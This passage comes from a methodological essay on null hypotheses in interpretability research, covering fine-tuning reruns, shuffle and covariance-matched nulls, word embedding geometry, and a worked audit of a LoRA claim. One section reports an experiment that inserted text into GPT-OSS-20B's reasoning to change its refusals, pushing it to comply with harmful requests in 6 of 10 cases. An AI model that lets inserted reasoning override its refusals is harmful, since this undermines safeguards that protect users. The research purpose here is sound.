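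A large z-score does not remove this limit. A z-score is the gap measured in standard deviations of the null scores, and converting it to a probability requires knowing the shape of their distribution far beyond the null scores observed. A large z-score can also be an artifact of rounding. Chen and colleagues once reported z = −30.7 for a similarity score recorded to four decimal places. The null scores took only three distinct values, and their standard deviation was less than half the rounding step of 0.0001. The researchers withdrew the figure and now use only statistics whose null spread is larger than the rounding step.

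### Reruns as the null

For claims about what fine-tuning did to a model, the natural null is another run of the same fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calls, using rank-16 adapters, and repeated the training with four new seeds. They measured the distance between two models as the fraction of links found in only one of them, out of all the links found in either. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.062 from the original model, and two reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Changing the seed alone could therefore produce more than half of the distance from the original, which a study with only one fine-tuned model could not have shown.

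Each of the four reruns was farther from the original than any two reruns were from each other. The gap corresponds to a z-score of about −18, yet the p-value is only guaranteed to be at most 1/5, because any of the five models (the original and four reruns) could have been the odd one out by chance. The six pairwise distances among the reruns do not count as six null scores because they share runs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all of them were outside the range, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

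This test treats the original model as one more rerun. That is accurate if fine-tuning only reshuffles links near the cutoff for the top 10,000, because a reshuffled set is then as far from the original set as from another reshuffled one. If each run instead changes its own separate set of links, the reruns are about twice as far from one another as from the original. Chen and colleagues call the assumption a modeling choice, and they treat changes within the range of the reruns as undetected rather than absent.

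A cheaper comparison avoids the assumption. They also trained four models for the same number of steps with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. All four moved less than any of the models trained on function calls. If the method made no difference, the eight distances would separate this cleanly with probability

2 × 4! × 4! / 8! = 1/35.

This is evidence that the two recipes differ, but the difference may come from their different learning rates rather than the training objective.

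Some recipes vary more from run to run than others, so using reruns of one as the null for another can hide a real change if the reruns are too noisy, or exaggerate it if they are too stable. The substitution happened to matter little in this study, where the z-score for function-call training would have been −19.8 instead of −17.8 against reruns of a reinforcement learning recipe.

A hardware mismatch caused a larger error. Chen and colleagues had computed the links for the original model and for most of the fine-tuned ones on different types of GPU, and tiny numerical differences changed which links made the top 10,000. In that analysis, after 12, 29 and 60 training steps, 0, 2 and 4 of the four DPO runs were farther from the original than any two runs were from each other, which looked like an effect that grows with training. When the researchers used a single type of GPU, the counts were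 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. The null has to match the real analysis, including the hardware, in everything except the structure under test.

### When almost everything beats the null

Shuffling is the most common null because it needs no new networks, but it often destroys too much of the data's structure. Patil and colleagues compared the activity of SAE latents with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave, across a grid of points in space and time. An obvious test is to shuffle a quantity's values among the points and check whether the correlation disappears. Every quantity they tried passed this test by more than five standard deviations.

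Shuffling a quantity's values across test points destroys its smoothness, so a shuffle test mostly detects that the quantity is smooth. With 4,000 test points, shuffled values typically correlate with a latent by only about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is already five standard deviations from zero. Two unrelated smooth patterns can easily correlate far more than that, for example because both happen to rise from left to right.

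They therefore built a null from 20 other networks, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. The untrained networks alone could not have given a p-value below 1/6. With all 20 the limit is 1/21, but the 15 trained networks are not fully independent because they cover only five equations, with three seeds each.

Linear probes on the trained networks exceeded the 95th percentile of this null for 16 of 25 quantities. For a network trained on the Burgers equation, which produces shocks, a probe explained 85% of the variance in the steepness of the solution, compared with a null threshold of 42.5%. For the heat equation, probes explained nearly all the variance in every network, trained or not. The trained heat network had learned its solution to within 0.1%, but the probe can't reveal what training added because the solution, a smooth bump, is so easy to read from any network.

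Patil and colleagues then recorded five predictions and their scoring rules before training networks on three new equations. They predicted, among other things, that probes would recover the individual terms of each equation far better from these networks than from 23 null networks. As a negative control, they predicted that probes for the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not beat the null by the required margin. All five predictions held. In one case, a probe explained 99% of the variance in the diffusion term, against a null threshold of 15%.

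Comparison with the other networks did not rule out the simple explanation that the hidden layer contains the solution itself and a probe can compute the terms from it. A formula using only position, time and the network's output explained 81 to 96% of the variance in the advection terms, so their high probe scores are weak evidence. For the diffusion terms, the formula explained only 36 to 70%, compared with 99% for the probe.

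*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about networks trained on gene activity, with increasingly strict nulls. The weakest null shuffled each activation entry separately across genes. Another shuffled the labels for which genes regulate which. A stricter version swapped these labels only between gene pairs with similar coexpression (how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together). The strictest test compared each result with the highest of the nulls' 95th percentiles.

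About 27 hypotheses passed their main null, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. Among the 15 or more large effects that vanished, one had improved predictions of gene regulation in all six combinations of tissue and data split, by 0.112 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it beat the null in only one of the six. Coexpression was confounding the results, as a smaller effect shows. A measure of distance between genes improved predictions by 0.017, but by only 0.008 when the null took coexpression into account. Genes with coordinated activity tend to be close together in the network and are also more likely to regulate one another, so part of the original improvement came from coexpression.

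Larger effects were not more likely to beat the null. Adding more biological annotations to the best method raised its improvement from 0.094 to 0.134, but the method went from beating its null in all 22 tests to beating it in none.

However, a stricter null is not always better. The gene vectors in one tissue contained more loops than shuffled vectors in 11 of 12 layers, but no layer had more loops than graphs with randomly rewired links between neighboring genes. Random rewiring tends to create loops, so the failure to exceed this null is hard to interpret.

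### When almost nothing beats the null

A covariance-matched null draws random vectors whose variance in every direction matches that of the real activations. It is usually a fairer reference than evenly spread random vectors, but it works poorly in models where a few activation entries are huge. Reblitz-Richardson used it to test how much of a direction's length lies in a three-dimensional subspace built from texts about moral questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random vectors pointed largely along it, as did the subspace. The null's 95th percentile was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the length within the subspace, and 0.995 for the cosine between two directions, so a real relationship would have had to be almost perfect to exceed it. In OLMo-3, where no dimension accounted for more than 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile for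 the cosine was 0.26.

The usual remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance before computing both the real score and the null. In Qwen, this raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39. After rescaling, the refusal direction had a larger component in the moral subspace (0.20) than control directions did (0.10). But when Reblitz-Richardson instead deleted the dominant dimensions, the refusal direction had a smaller component (0.21) than the controls (0.45 to 0.55). If two reasonable corrections give opposite results, the data at that position are not enough to answer the question, and the experiment needs different prompts or a different token.

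A null that is too demanding is harder to notice than one that is too weak, because the result looks like an ordinary negative finding. It helps to include a positive control, a case where the structure is known to be present and the analysis should detect it. Reblitz-Richardson took directions for moral concepts and measured how much of each lay in the subspace spanned by the others. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, these scores were 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Because even the moral directions failed the test, a low score for refusal at that token could not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

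The low effective dimension of the activations at that token, only 14.7, explains the failure. A three-dimensional subspace captures about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of the length of a typical random vector in such a space, and the positive controls scored no better. At tokens in the request itself, the effective dimension was 40 or more.

Experiments on behavior can have the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the reasoning of the model GPT-OSS-20B to change whether it refused a request. Text suggesting that a harmless request was harmful made the model refuse in 7 of 7 cases. Text suggesting that a harmful request was acceptable changed 0 of 7 refusals, so the model seemed to shift only toward refusal. The confidence interval around this asymmetry had a width of zero because it came from resampling seven identical outcomes. But the model already refused the harmful requests so firmly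 that a small shift toward compliance would not have changed its answers. In a later series with texts of increasing strength, the strongest made it comply in 6 of 10 cases.

### Four nulls for the shape of word embeddings

In *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, Quigley (2026) applied several nulls to the same vectors, which makes each null's contribution easier to see. The vectors, with 300 numbers each, came from word2vec and GloVe, a similar method, and Quigley scaled them to length 1. One statistic estimates the local dimension from the distances between a word and its 20 nearest neighbors. In m dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows like rᵐ, so the neighbors' distances give an estimate of m.

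The estimated number of dimensions was 26 for GloVe and 27 for word2vec. Evenly spread random vectors gave very different values, but that comparison is weak evidence because almost every statistic in the study differed from this null. The stronger evidence is that the estimates were also far below those for covariance-matched vectors, which were 61 and 71. The matched vectors fill all 300 dimensions, so the estimator is far off in absolute terms, and 26 should not be read as the number of dimensions that word meanings occupy.

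A third null permutes each of the 300 coordinates separately across words, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The local dimension also differed from its value under this null, so neither the covariance nor the distributions of the individual coordinates explain it alone.

None of these comparisons shows that the gap comes from language. To test that, Quigley trained new vectors on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on three copies with the words shuffled within large blocks. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts. With skip-gram, a version of word2vec, the vectors from intact text had a local dimension 33.8 below their covariance-matched null. The vectors from shuffled text were only 4.6 below their own null, or 13% of the original gap. With GloVe, the gap disappeared. Low local dimension therefore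 depends mostly on which words occur together. With three shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, so this conclusion is based on the size of the difference.

Another statistic measures how much the neighborhoods of nearby words overlap. Skip-gram vectors exceeded their covariance-matched null on intact text, but vectors from shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. The vectors from shuffled text reached their score through a few words that were neighbors of almost everything. Their most connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in the vectors from intact text. A null can match a real score for a different reason, so the 91% figure does not show that word frequency explains nearly all of the excess, and Quigley leaves the source of the overlap open.

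The claim that word vectors are arranged like a tree held up less well. It relies on a ratio that is low for tree-like data. With vectors scaled to length 1, the ratio was 0.095 for GloVe and 0.107 for covariance-matched vectors, a difference within two standard deviations. Without that scaling, GloVe's ratio was clearly below its null, at 0.047 against 0.097. But vectors trained on shuffled text showed the same kind of drop, so word frequency and vector length are enough to produce it.

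Quigley also checked whether the nulls preserved the properties they were meant to. For word2vec, scaling the random vectors to length 1 had distorted their covariance, and their effective dimension was 13 standard deviations too low. The true gap in local dimension is therefore probably larger than the reported one.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical paper reports that eight LoRA fine-tunes share a seven-dimensional subspace and have similar A matrices, and concludes that their eight tasks draw on shared knowledge. The adapted weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, each adapter has rank 8, and all eight runs use the training script's default seed.

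The first check is to count the vectors. The researchers multiplied out each update BA, wrote its 16.8 million entries as one vector and applied PCA to the eight vectors. PCA subtracts their mean, so seven components explain all the variance for any eight updates. It would have been a finding if three components had been enough. With unrelated updates of equal size, each component would hold about a seventh of the variance, so a first component with 40% would also need an explanation.

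Subtracting the mean also removed the best place to look for something shared by all eight updates. If the updates have equal length, the squared length of their mean divided by the squared length of one update is 0.125 when they are unrelated and 0.30 when their average pairwise cosine is 0.2. The researchers should have reported this ratio before subtracting the mean.

The k − 1 limit depends on what counts as a data point. Kaushik and colleagues included a set of eight Flan-T5 models in their study of universal subspaces, but the seven-dimensional limit does not apply there because their method treats each row or column of the weight matrices as a data point, which gives thousands of points. With our eight adapters, that method would have a different limit. Eight A matrices with eight rows each span at most 64 of the 4,096 input dimensions, and barely more than eight if they start from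 the same values and change little during training.

As another check, on the similarity of the A matrices, the researchers can regenerate the starting A from the seed in seconds and compare it with each trained A before retraining anything. If every trained A still overlaps almost perfectly with the starting matrix, the trained matrices must also overlap with one another. Given Ban and Ji's seed experiment, this outcome is likely. An adapter can work even if A is never trained. *LoRA-FA* (2023) describes a method that freezes A at its random start and trains only B. Llama3-8B scored 75.6 on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K with this method.

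A further check is to retrain all eight adapters, each with its own seed, and compare them with random subspaces of equal rank. The chance overlap is 8/4,096, or 0.0020, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. If the A matrices now overlap by 0.002, their earlier similarity came from the shared seed. In the same test, the subspaces of output directions spanned by the B matrices might overlap by 0.20, a hundred times the chance level.

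The researchers should not go back to comparing the full updates BA. With different seeds, the A matrices are nearly orthogonal, so two updates would typically have a cosine of 0.016 or less even if their B matrices were identical. A cosine near zero would therefore be guaranteed and would not be evidence that the tasks have nothing in common.

Random subspaces are also too weak a null for the overlap of 0.20, because all eight adapters modify the same base model. A stronger null is a second set of eight adapters, again with new seeds, trained on the same prompts but with the answers shuffled within each task. If their B matrices overlapped by 0.15, the original overlap would exceed this null by 0.05.

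A permutation test can be applied to the remaining difference of 0.05. If correct answers had no effect, the two adapters for each task would be interchangeable, and swapping them within tasks gives 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements. If three of these, including the actual one, give a difference of at least 0.05, then p = 3/256, or about 0.012. The 28 pairs among eight adapters are not 28 independent observations, for the same reason that six distances between four reruns are not six null scores.

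The claim that remains is that, in one matrix of one base model, the output directions of the adapters for these eight tasks overlap by 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the answers do not match the prompts. The extra 0.05 may come from shared knowledge. It may also come from copying, because correct answers often repeat words from the prompt and all eight adapters may have learned to repeat them.
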